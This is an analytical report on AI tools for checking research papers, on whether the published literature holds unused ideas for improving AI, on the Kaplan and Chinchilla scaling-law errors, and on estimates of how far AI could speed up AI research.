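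Nobody knows whether AI tools are making errors in proofs, calculations and experiments more common. More machine learning papers now contain AI writing. NeurIPS ran a detector on submissions to its position paper track and found that the share it scored as at least half AI-written rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026. In the track for datasets and evaluations, the share rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. But more AI writing doesn't necessarily mean more errors, since an author who has an LLM write the text may also have it check the mathematics. Bianchi's checker flagged more possible errors in newer papers, but that trend began before AI tools were common and may partly reflect how the checker processes newer papers.

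Counts of retractions and corrections leave out many of the errors that AI review removes, because journals publish no notice when an author fixes a mistake before submitting a paper. A field's papers could therefore become more accurate without any increase in published corrections.

Three measurements would help settle the question. Researchers could run the same checker on random samples of papers from each year since 2018 and have experts verify the errors it flags. Using one checker throughout would prevent improvements in checkers from being mistaken for a rise in errors. Researchers could also report a random half of the verified errors to the authors and journals, then compare how many in each half were corrected a year later. That would replace the illustration's guess of 5% with a measured figure. Finally, a conference could offer a checker to a random half of its authors and count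 the errors in both groups' final papers.

The results would be more informative if researchers weighted each error by how many people rely on it, because one false formula that other laboratories build on does more harm than a hundred wrong equation numbers.

### Checking before publication

An error takes less work to fix while the authors are still writing the paper. They know the notation, have the data and can dismiss a false alarm quickly. No editor has to make a ruling, and no reader has relied on the mistake yet. At 15 minutes per flag, Bianchi's average of 4.66 flags per paper would take each team about 70 minutes. Across 2,500 papers that is the same 2,900 hours, but the checking would be done by people who already have a reason to do it.

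*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this approach with available results. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) splits a manuscript into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each section with the whole paper as context, and a final agent merges their reports, removes repeats and searches the web for signs of invented facts. The design is meant to avoid overwhelming authors with comments, which can happen when a model simply reads a paper many times. If each reading raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error, ten readings produce about 100 issues and, on average, one critical error.

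In the team's own test on 29 admitted errors in mathematics and computer science papers, PAT found 90%, while the underlying model alone found 55%. In the trial, authors received one PAT review for each of more than 4,700 submissions to ICML and STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, before the deadline. The trial used an older Google model.

| Response | ICML (733 authors) | STOC (124 authors) |
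|---|---|---|
| Found theory errors that took over an hour to fix | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Led to new experiments | 31% | not reported |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 64.8% | 55.8% |
| Would use PAT again | 92.1% | 97% |

One author wrote that PAT had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and that fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. About 274 of the 857 respondents reported a theory error that took more than an hour to fix. These are self-reports, and the respondents were self-selected and represent at most 18% of the submissions. Even if PAT found nothing serious for anyone else, those 274 would account for about 6% of all submissions, assuming each had a different one.

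Nearly all of the ICML respondents wanted to use PAT again, even though more than a third did not rate its feedback as mostly factual. Authors evidently tolerate many false alarms when they can recognise them. An editor who received the same feedback on a paper would need to consult an expert to identify the false alarms.

Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing the obvious mistakes with PAT can make a weak paper look stronger, so referees may need more effort to notice that its main idea fails. Checking before submission also doesn't correct papers already in print or stop authors who knowingly submit invented data. Journals can screen for some of those authors' manuscripts. Three journals now run Scancar's model on cancer manuscripts as they arrive, and people make the final decision.

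### Reviewers that agree too much, and authors who write for them

Human referees often disagree. At NeurIPS in 2021, two separate committees judged the same 10% of submissions and reached different decisions on 23% of them. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, committees that picked papers at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might one day be more consistent, though a model could also be consistent by making the same mistake every time.

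Adding reviewers helps less when they share blind spots. Two checkers who each find 60% of the errors will together find 84% if they miss different ones by chance, but only 60% if they always miss the same ones. In Litvak's test, repeated runs of one model added nothing, but different models together found many more errors. If an author, two referees and an editor all consult the same model, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. AI is already common enough in refereeing for this to matter. The detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules.

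Agreement among AI reviewers does a different kind of harm on questions of taste. Jayaram and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may hold only mainstream views and so dampen debate, especially in the humanities. An unusual paper that one referee in three would have supported might then get no support.

Authors can also learn which wording and claims an AI reviewer objects to. A team with unlimited access to the reviewer may revise a paper until the objections stop, even if the result is still wrong. Honest authors may do this without noticing, by adding phrases that prevent objections and dropping claims that trigger them.

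Secrecy makes this harder. The three journals that use Scancar's model do not tell authors when it flags their papers, so that paper mills cannot adapt their templates to avoid detection. But PAT is useful because authors see everything it finds. Journals could let authors use one checker and privately run a different one, which would also reduce the risk of shared blind spots. Someone would then have to check the second set of flags.

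## What AI research could gain from its own literature

Many machine learning ideas are quick to test, so some people who expect rapid AI progress think automated researchers could make large gains just by working through published ideas.

They call this supply an innovation overhang. In their view, published computer science and neuroscience are full of loose ends, and trying forgotten ideas on modern hardware would produce many successes even if most attempts failed. The argument needs four premises:

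1. The literature contains unused ideas that would improve AI.
2. Machines can pick them out cheaply.
3. An idea that works in a small test also works in a large model.
4. The leading laboratories do not already have these ideas.

If only the fourth is false, universities and small companies could still catch up by reading, but the most capable models would gain nothing.

### Ideas that waited for years

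Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, are a well-known example of a neglected idea. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described the method in 2015. A program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a picture until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo each step. The network can then turn fresh noise into a new picture. The early results were blurry, and most researchers preferred a rival method that made sharper images. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used a better network, trained it simply to predict the noise, and got pictures as good as the rival's. Two years later, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion used diffusion models.

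An AI that read the 2015 paper in 2016 probably could not have saved all five of those years. Ho's team used network designs that appeared after 2015, and rerunning the original experiment would have produced the same blurry pictures. The AI would have had to guess that this method, out of many with mediocre results, would improve greatly with a different network and a simpler training target.

Another idea came from connecting two existing papers. In 1962 Robert Gallager published a method for decoding error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. In 1982 Judea Pearl introduced belief propagation, a way to work out probabilities in a network of related events. Pearl wanted exact answers, so he restricted the method to networks without loops. Gallager had accepted approximate answers in networks with loops but had not noticed that his method worked on problems outside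 coding. In 1996 Radford Neal recognised that the two methods were the same. Anyone who had read both papers could have seen this without running an experiment, so an AI that compares papers across fields might have found the connection up to 14 years earlier.

An overhang consists of ideas that nobody has used yet. Tests of large batches of published ideas are better evidence of how many there are than a few famous rescues, because people did eventually use the rescued ideas.

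### Published gains under fair comparison

A Google team led by Sharan Narang ran such a test in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all LLMs, and researchers have published many changes that are supposed to improve it. Narang's team put dozens of them into the same code and tried them on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly small changes, or had been developed in the same code that the team was using. The team did not tune the settings separately for each change, so some of those that failed might have worked with their own tuning, though that would also make them take more work to adopt.

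Claims about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, have shrunk in the same way. Inventors of new optimisers often report training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen, David Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned ten optimisers with equal care. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. One reason for the inflated claims was that they compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training a small model up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser could appear to double the speed without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

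A 1.1-fold speed-up is worth having, since it would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured whether many such gains add up to a large one, using improvements that researchers had already adopted. They changed one component of a small model at a time and recorded how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components gave a less than twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would need 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The measured figure was 7.9, perhaps because several improvements correct the same weakness.

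The same shortfall would reduce the value of an overhang. If the literature held 20 unused ideas that each made training 5% more efficient, and the gains multiplied fully, training would become 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times as efficient. Gundlach's combined gain was 67% of the predicted one on a logarithmic scale, and the same ratio would reduce 2.7 to about 1.9.

### A few large innovations

Gundlach and colleagues began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than a factor of 100, even after adding generous estimates from the literature for better data and other changes they hadn't tested. They then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023,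 they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The breakdown below gives each share on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |

If the unused ideas in the literature are all ordinary improvements, then on these figures they would be worth little compared with one more idea like the Transformer. A search can find small improvements by trying many candidates, but nobody knows whether an idea as important as the Transformer has been published and left unused.

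The figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is more than a million times the smallest one used to fit the curves. If Gundlach and colleagues had tuned the LSTM more thoroughly at every size, its disadvantage might have been smaller. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better training data or many small innovations they did not count could explain the gap. They stop at 2023 and leave out reasoning models, which other researchers estimate were worth about a tenfold increase in training computation. So the small changes may matter more than the table suggests, and new kinds of improvement may matter even more.

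### Predicting which ideas will work

Testing every idea in the literature would take a great deal of labour. In one experiment, researchers needed an average of 103.4 hours to carry out each of 35 new ideas about prompting LLMs. At that rate, testing one idea from each of the 5,355 papers that ICLR accepted in 2026 would take one person about 277 working years. Agents can do some of this work, but the experiments also use computing power, so the overhang argument depends on choosing the right ideas to test.

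In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could tell which of two competing methods had won on most of the benchmarks in a paper. They took pairs of methods from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with an agent that searched for related papers and summarised them. They then tested this system on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

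The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and more advanced models of the time, such as o3, scored about the same. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is slightly unfair because they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted contradictory answers as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score only 25%.

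Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 53.0% on a sample of 600 pairs when it had summaries of complete papers and 38.8% when it had only abstracts, which biased it towards older ideas. Training the model to explain its reasoning before answering removed the benefit, probably because its explanations were poor.

To compare the system with people, the team recruited 25 researchers in language processing and chose 45 difficult pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

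| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The best experts had an advantage because the team selected them by their scores on these same pairs. But the test used only 45 pairs, so the seven-pair difference between the system and the majority is less certain than it looks in percentages. Specialists did no better than chance at predicting experiments in their own field, which may be the more interesting result.

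Another problem is that the correct answers came from the papers themselves. If authors tune their own method carefully and the rival badly, as the optimiser study found, the system learns to predict which method a paper will report as the winner, which is easier and less useful than predicting which method is better. Agents in the ICML reruns often failed to reproduce published claims, which is another reason for caution.

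A small test on unpublished ideas avoids most of this problem. It used 35 prompting ideas, half of them invented by an AI, that other researchers had already tested but whose results they had never posted online. The system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs that didn't tie, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

An accuracy of 64% would save some work. Suppose that exactly one of two ideas works and each takes 103 hours to test. Testing them in random order takes 155 hours on average until the working idea has been tested. Starting with the system's choice reduces this to 141 hours, or to 127 if the accuracy were 77%. The saving could be larger with a long list of candidates, but Wen and colleagues tested only pairs.

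In May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* revisited the problem using results from Papers with Code, a now-defunct site that ranked methods by benchmark score. Specially trained smaller models matched or beat frontier models without that training, so general improvements in LLMs had not yet made it unnecessary. The work covers only language processing and does not measure how much the predictions would help someone draw up a shortlist. Testing newer models would also require newer papers.

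### Whether small tests predict large models

A common reply to the overhang argument is that researchers can learn little about large models from small experiments. A commenter on *Slow Corporations as an Intuition Pump for AI R&D* says researchers have published many ideas that looked good on small budgets but didn't help, or did harm, at larger scales and in combination with existing methods. In the optimiser study, for example, most of the gain had disappeared by 1.2 billion parameters, and the largest current models are far bigger.

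Small tests can also fail to show that an idea is good. When an LLM writes text, it stores numbers about every earlier word for each of its attention heads, the parts that relate each word to earlier ones. In multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, all the heads share one set of these numbers, so a model with 64 heads needs about a sixty-fourth of the memory to store them. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* explains that the benefit was not obvious in the first tests because they used small models, which had memory to spare. The saving became important as models grew, and PaLM and Falcon both used the method. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up small networks in 2016 and still helps large ones.

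*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows what this could mean for automated research, using a deliberately extreme model. If *A* is the quality of the available algorithms and *T* is the computation used for training, then in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) capability is:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until more computation is available. If an AI extracted every useful idea from the literature in a week, further progress would then depend on building new data centres.

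The paper also offers another reading of Gundlach's results. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such algorithms. In that case, methods that help small models may be the more neglected part of the literature. They would do more for a model that runs on a phone than for a frontier model.

Small experiments can still identify useful methods. Gundlach's modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM even at the smallest scale, so a small experiment would have shown that it was a major advance, though not how major. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that developers could have found about half of them with no more computation than OpenAI used in 2019 to train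 GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards. His list contains only ideas that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many false leads small experiments also produce.

Researchers can reduce the number of false leads by testing an idea at several model sizes and following the trend. A gain that falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grow is a warning, while a rising gain justifies more testing. This takes more compute than a single small run but much less than a full-scale one. The trend can still be badly misleading, as the history of scaling laws shows.

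### The scaling-law error

A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more training text. A larger model learns more from each word but needs more computation per word. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), so doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

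In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models, recorded which size did best at each amount of computation, and concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best size grows as computation to the power 0.73. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and got a power of about 0.5. With 100 times more computation, the best model would be about 29 times larger under the first rule and about 10 times larger under the second.

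| Rule | Growth in model size | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times | 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann, 2022 | 100^0.5 = 10 times | 100^0.5 = 10 times |

Hoffmann's team tested their rule on a model called Chinchilla. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about the same computation to train, but it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on most tasks. It also took less computation to run, because the computation for each generated word depends on the size of the model.

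According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced Kaplan's error to small models, a parameter count that left out embeddings, and a warm-up of constant length. Embeddings are the numbers that represent each token, and in a small model they can outnumber all the other parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network with 4 layers and a width of 256 has about 13 million embedding parameters and 3 million others. A network with 16 layers and a width of 1,024 has about 51 million embedding parameters and 201 million others. The larger network has 16 times as many parameters as the smaller one when embeddings are counted, but 64 times as many when they aren't. Leaving them out therefore made the best model size appear to grow much faster than it did.

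The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's team used a 3,000-step warm-up for every run, which took up much of a short run but little of a long one. This distorted the results for small budgets and tilted the curve. Hoffmann's team had suspected a different setting, the way the learning rate falls later in training. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) tested this and found it was not essential, so the first published explanation of the error was also at least partly wrong.

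Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, so a developer who still followed the old rule would have wasted about 73% of the computation. This assumes that developers followed the published rules, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. The estimate would be smaller for smaller budgets, and it leaves out the extra computation used to run models that were larger than necessary.

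### What a careful reader could have caught

All three causes were visible in the 2020 paper. Kaplan's team said it left out embeddings, gave the length of the warm-up and listed its model sizes. An AI checker might have flagged each as a risk, but it would probably also have flagged many other choices that turned out to be harmless. It could not have worked out the correct exponent from the text, because the paper's own data supported 0.73.

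A quick test might not have helped either, because the two rules lead to similar efficiency within the range Kaplan's team studied and diverge only at larger compute budgets. Someone had to train new models, but Porian's team needed only models with fewer than a billion parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected the causes of the discrepancy one at a time until their result was close to Hoffmann's. An agent that suspected the embeddings or the warm-up in 2020 could have run the same experiment. The hard part would have been picking this paper and these settings out of everything else worth checking.

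Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) explained much of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results with hardly any new training. They used Hoffmann's formula to calculate what Kaplan's team would have seen with small models and embeddings left out of the parameter count, and got an exponent close to the one Kaplan's team published. The calculation depended on models Hoffmann's team had already trained, so Pearce and Song could explain the error from existing work only after an experiment had exposed it.

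The Chinchilla paper had a mistake of its own, and this one could be found from the paper alone. One of Hoffmann's three methods fitted a formula for the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The model size that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation grows as computation to the power β/(α + β). The Chinchilla paper gave α as 0.34 and β as 0.28, so the power was 0.45. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure. The original formula fitted these runs badly. Its stated margins of error were also far too narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 experiments and the original team had probably run fewer than 500. That team's fitting program had stopped too early. Refitting the formula gave an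 α of about 0.35 and a β of about 0.37, for a power of 0.51. With 100 times more computation, the best model would then be about 11 times larger instead of 8.

An AI agent could plausibly do this kind of check today, since it needs a figure, some code and a suspicion that the numbers are too precise. But the correction changed little in practice, because Hoffmann's other two methods had already given about 0.5 and Chinchilla was close to the right balance. A reader could not have proved the more consequential error in this pair of papers, which took hundreds of training runs to expose.

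### What the leading laboratories already know

DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, so every developer could use it. A company that found a similar error today might not publish it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training method, data and computation out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

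This secrecy weakens the overhang argument when applied to the companies that matter most to it. Their researchers read the public literature and can test its ideas on models that no university can afford. Some ideas that look neglected to outsiders may already be in use there, and others may have failed in unpublished tests, which an outside agent would repeat.

Good public ideas can also reach large models quickly. Muon, one of the faster optimisers in the 2025 comparison, first appeared in late 2024. By July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. If developers usually move this fast, the ideas they haven't adopted will mostly be hard to recognise, hard to combine with existing methods or not very good.

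A company's own records, however, may hold an overhang of unused findings. They include failed runs, half-finished projects and results at scales that outsiders never see. These records would show an agent which published ideas had already failed and at what scale, which most papers don't report. The companies with the most computation would probably gain more from their records than anyone could from the public literature. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest improvements grow with scale, these companies would also gain more from each new method than companies with less computation.

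Smaller developers might gain more from an agent that reads the whole literature, because they have fewer people to follow it and fewer private results. Some of what they need is public, since companies such as DeepSeek have described their training methods in detail. Much of the benefit would be in helping them catch up with the leading developers, which would not advance the frontier itself.

### How long the supply would last

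Even if all four premises hold, harvesting old ideas depletes the supply. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D* (2026) compares research to an orchard in which each generation of AI models can reach only the lower fruit. On a loose reading of the evidence, it estimates that agents in March 2026 could improve the best known solution to an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional work would. They then stalled until someone provided a stronger model or better supporting software. The expected pattern is a jump in progress with each new generation, followed by a return to human-led work.

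An innovation overhang would probably behave the same way. Agents would first test the ideas that are easy to recognise and test, and their success rate would fall as they moved on to the rest. New papers and new combinations of methods would keep adding to the supply of ideas, but large tests of them would compete with training the next model for computing power.

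## How much AI development could speed up

AI developers who use AI to review the literature could reach more capable models sooner. Their researchers would spend fewer hours reading and checking on every project, and they might also find a batch of useful ideas in the innovation overhang. These gains need separate estimates because the time savings recur, while the batch of ideas comes only once. Most of the inputs to these estimates are assumptions, and some of them change the results a great deal.

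### Hours saved on reading and checking

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Suppose reading and checking take 15% of a researcher's time and AI makes both ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours would then take 86.5 hours, with 85 hours of other work and 1.5 hours of reading and checking, so research would be 1.16 times as fast. Even if reading and checking took no time, the other 85 hours would remain, and the speed-up could not exceed 1.18.

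| Share of time spent reading and checking | AI makes it 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Once the AI is fairly fast, the share of time matters much more than further increases in its speed. *s* also has to account for the time people spend verifying what the AI reports. If the 1.5 hours of reading require three hours of verification, reading and checking together are only 3.3 times as fast, and the overall speed-up falls from 1.16 to 1.12.

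### How much time researchers spend on the literature

The 15% is a guess, but interviews give some idea of whether it is reasonable. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Seven mentioned studying other people's work, typically in a literature review early in a project. One described it as a short check that an idea was new. None said how many hours it took, but all eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One said that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. That person's reading has to fit into the other 40%, along with planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues, so it could take 15% of their time or only 5%.

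The answer also depends on what counts as checking. The same participant had spent at least a month programming and testing different published versions of sparse attention, a way to reduce the computation a Transformer needs. If checking includes rebuilding other people's methods to see whether they work, it could take well over 15% of research time.

Owen suggests recording researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of AI research tasks for tracking what fraction AI has automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the list to the company's own coding agents. The list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Studying outside work is one of several activities under "analyse". But OpenAI counted the text that agents produced, which does not show how many hours its researchers spend reading.

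Owen's interviews took place before agents wrote most of the code at some companies. As coding gets faster, reading takes up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a 100-hour project consisted of 60 hours of coding, 15 of reading and 25 of everything else. If coding becomes four times as fast, the project takes 55 hours, 27% of which is reading. Making reading ten times as fast then cuts the project to 41.5 hours, a further speed-up of 1.33, compared with 1.16 if coding had stayed at its original speed. This assumes that the tools that sped up coding have not already sped up reading, which they probably have to some extent.

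### What a batch of old ideas is worth in months

Suppose ideas from the literature make training *G* times as efficient, and efficiency normally grows *g*-fold each year. Ordinary progress would multiply efficiency by *g*ᵗ in *t* years, so the batch is worth the number of years for which *g*ᵗ equals *G*:

*t* = ln *G* ÷ ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If efficiency triples every year, a batch that doubles it equals ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 0.63 years of algorithmic progress.

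That is how long researchers would have needed to find an equal improvement by themselves. A new capability would arrive sooner by less than that, because developers also keep adding chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the computation used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows 15-fold. Doubling efficiency would then bring a capability forward by only 0.26 years, or about three months.

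The rate of efficiency growth is uncertain. The paper cites estimates of about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process. The table shows how many months different gains would be worth.

| Gain in efficiency | Efficiency grows 3-fold, no added computation | Effective compute grows 15-fold | Effective compute grows 50-fold |
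|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 times | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3.7 times | 14.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

The last column combines a tenfold gain in efficiency with a fivefold increase in computation. The last row shows a gain as large as the Chinchilla correction. Any given gain saves less time when AI is already improving faster.

Finding the ideas would take resources, which would offset some of the benefit. If testing them used 10% of the computation that would otherwise have gone into training, developers would lose about half a month at 15-fold growth, or a third of the benefit of a 1.4-fold gain. There would also be no benefit if researchers would have found the same ideas anyway before the capability arrived.

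### Moving a date and changing the slope

On a graph of AI capability over time, a one-off gain raises the line without changing its slope, so AI reaches every later level the same number of months sooner. A lasting speed-up makes the line steeper, so the time saved keeps growing.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a one-off doubling of algorithmic efficiency saves 3.1 months, whether a capability is one year away or six. If research becomes 1.16 times as fast and algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion, efficiency grows 3.56-fold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute grows 17.8-fold instead of 15-fold. This saves 0.7 months on a capability one year away, 2.1 months on one three years away and 4.3 months on one six years away. The lasting speed-up saves more time than the one-off doubling only for capabilities more than four years away.

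The faster pace may not last, because improvements tend to get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and eight co-authors, allows for this. It assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. In its model, this means that a 1% rise in effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. A one-time 16% rise in effort would therefore leave algorithms about 16% more efficient than they would have been, and progress would then return to its old rate. At 15-fold annual growth, that gain would bring the capability forward by less than three weeks, however far away it is.

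The slope would stay steeper only if the AI tools kept improving. Saving time on reading alone wouldn't be enough, because the speed-up reaches its maximum of 1.18 once reading takes no time.

### Experiments that wait for computing power

Even the 16% may be too high, because AI research also needs experiments. If a laboratory can run only 100 experiments a month, it will still run 100 when its researchers read faster and propose 116.

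Such queues appear to exist. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is based on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on faster progress, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an explosion of new ideas and projects among its staff, far more than the company can pursue. An agent that adds another thousand ideas from old papers would not increase the company's capacity to pursue them.

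In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, and increases for other models made up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable and will be put to other uses when controls block one. Researchers evidently had other work ready, although some of it may have mattered less to them.

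If a company divides its budget sensibly between researchers' labour and computing power, each input's share of spending shows roughly how much research output responds to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this rule and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. On those figures, a 16% increase in effective labour raises research effort by only about 5%. The paper also cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computing power.

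Better use of the literature could add experiments to the queue, but it could also remove wasteful ones. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 monthly experiments repeat something others have already tried, or build on a published result that is false. If an AI catches these in advance and researchers run 20 useful experiments instead, the laboratory gets 100 useful results from the computing power that used to produce 80. That is a 1.25-fold improvement, more than faster reading could achieve under the 15% assumption. Applying Amdahl's law to researchers' hours doesn't capture this gain, because the hours haven't changed. The laboratory also doesn't have to wait for a journal to correct the false result, so the low rate of published corrections matters less here.

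It is unclear whether 20% is realistic, and Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought that good researchers already choose well, that noise in the data limits how much anyone could improve on their choices, and that past experiments give little guidance about future ones. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so an AI that found more of them could make a large difference. One suggestion was for AI systems to review the entire research literature, which no person could do. The interviewees expected larger gains in small experiments, where programming is often most of the work, than in large ones, which researchers usually test at a smaller scale first.

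Anthropic tested a related skill using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course. It showed AI models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, it chose the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would therefore replace many good decisions with worse ones. The advice would be most useful as a warning to reconsider a decision, like a flag on a suspicious equation.

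### Whether the gains compound

A better model might review papers better and so help researchers build the next model faster. This feedback loop can speed up progress permanently or die out, depending on how strong it is.

Suppose a 10% gain in research effort leads to a better model, which adds another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on. The gains shrink each time, and their total approaches 25%. If each gain instead produced a larger one, progress would keep accelerating even without more researchers or chips.

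*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much AI progress would have to increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. In past data, doubling training computation added about 4.5 points, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain would have to roughly double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

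The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for programming was still in doubt. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimate, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. According to the paper, that estimate is too high. A twofold gain would mean only 4.4% per point. An initial 10% gain would eventually grow to about 23% at 9% per point, and to about 14% at 4.4%.

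These figures are averages over more than a year, and the paper argues that each point is probably worth more now than it was at the start. A short note on the paper, METR (2026), calls the calibration very loose and the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the least certain part. The two co-authors who wrote it could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

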